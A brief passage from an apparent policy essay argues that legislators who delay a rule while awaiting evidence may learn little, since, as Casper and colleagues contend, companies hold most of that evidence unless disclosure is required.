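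The calculation assumes that the evidence will arrive in two years whatever legislators do. Casper and his colleagues doubt this, because companies hold most of the evidence. If they are right, a legislature that waits without requiring disclosure will have gone two years without the rule and learned little.
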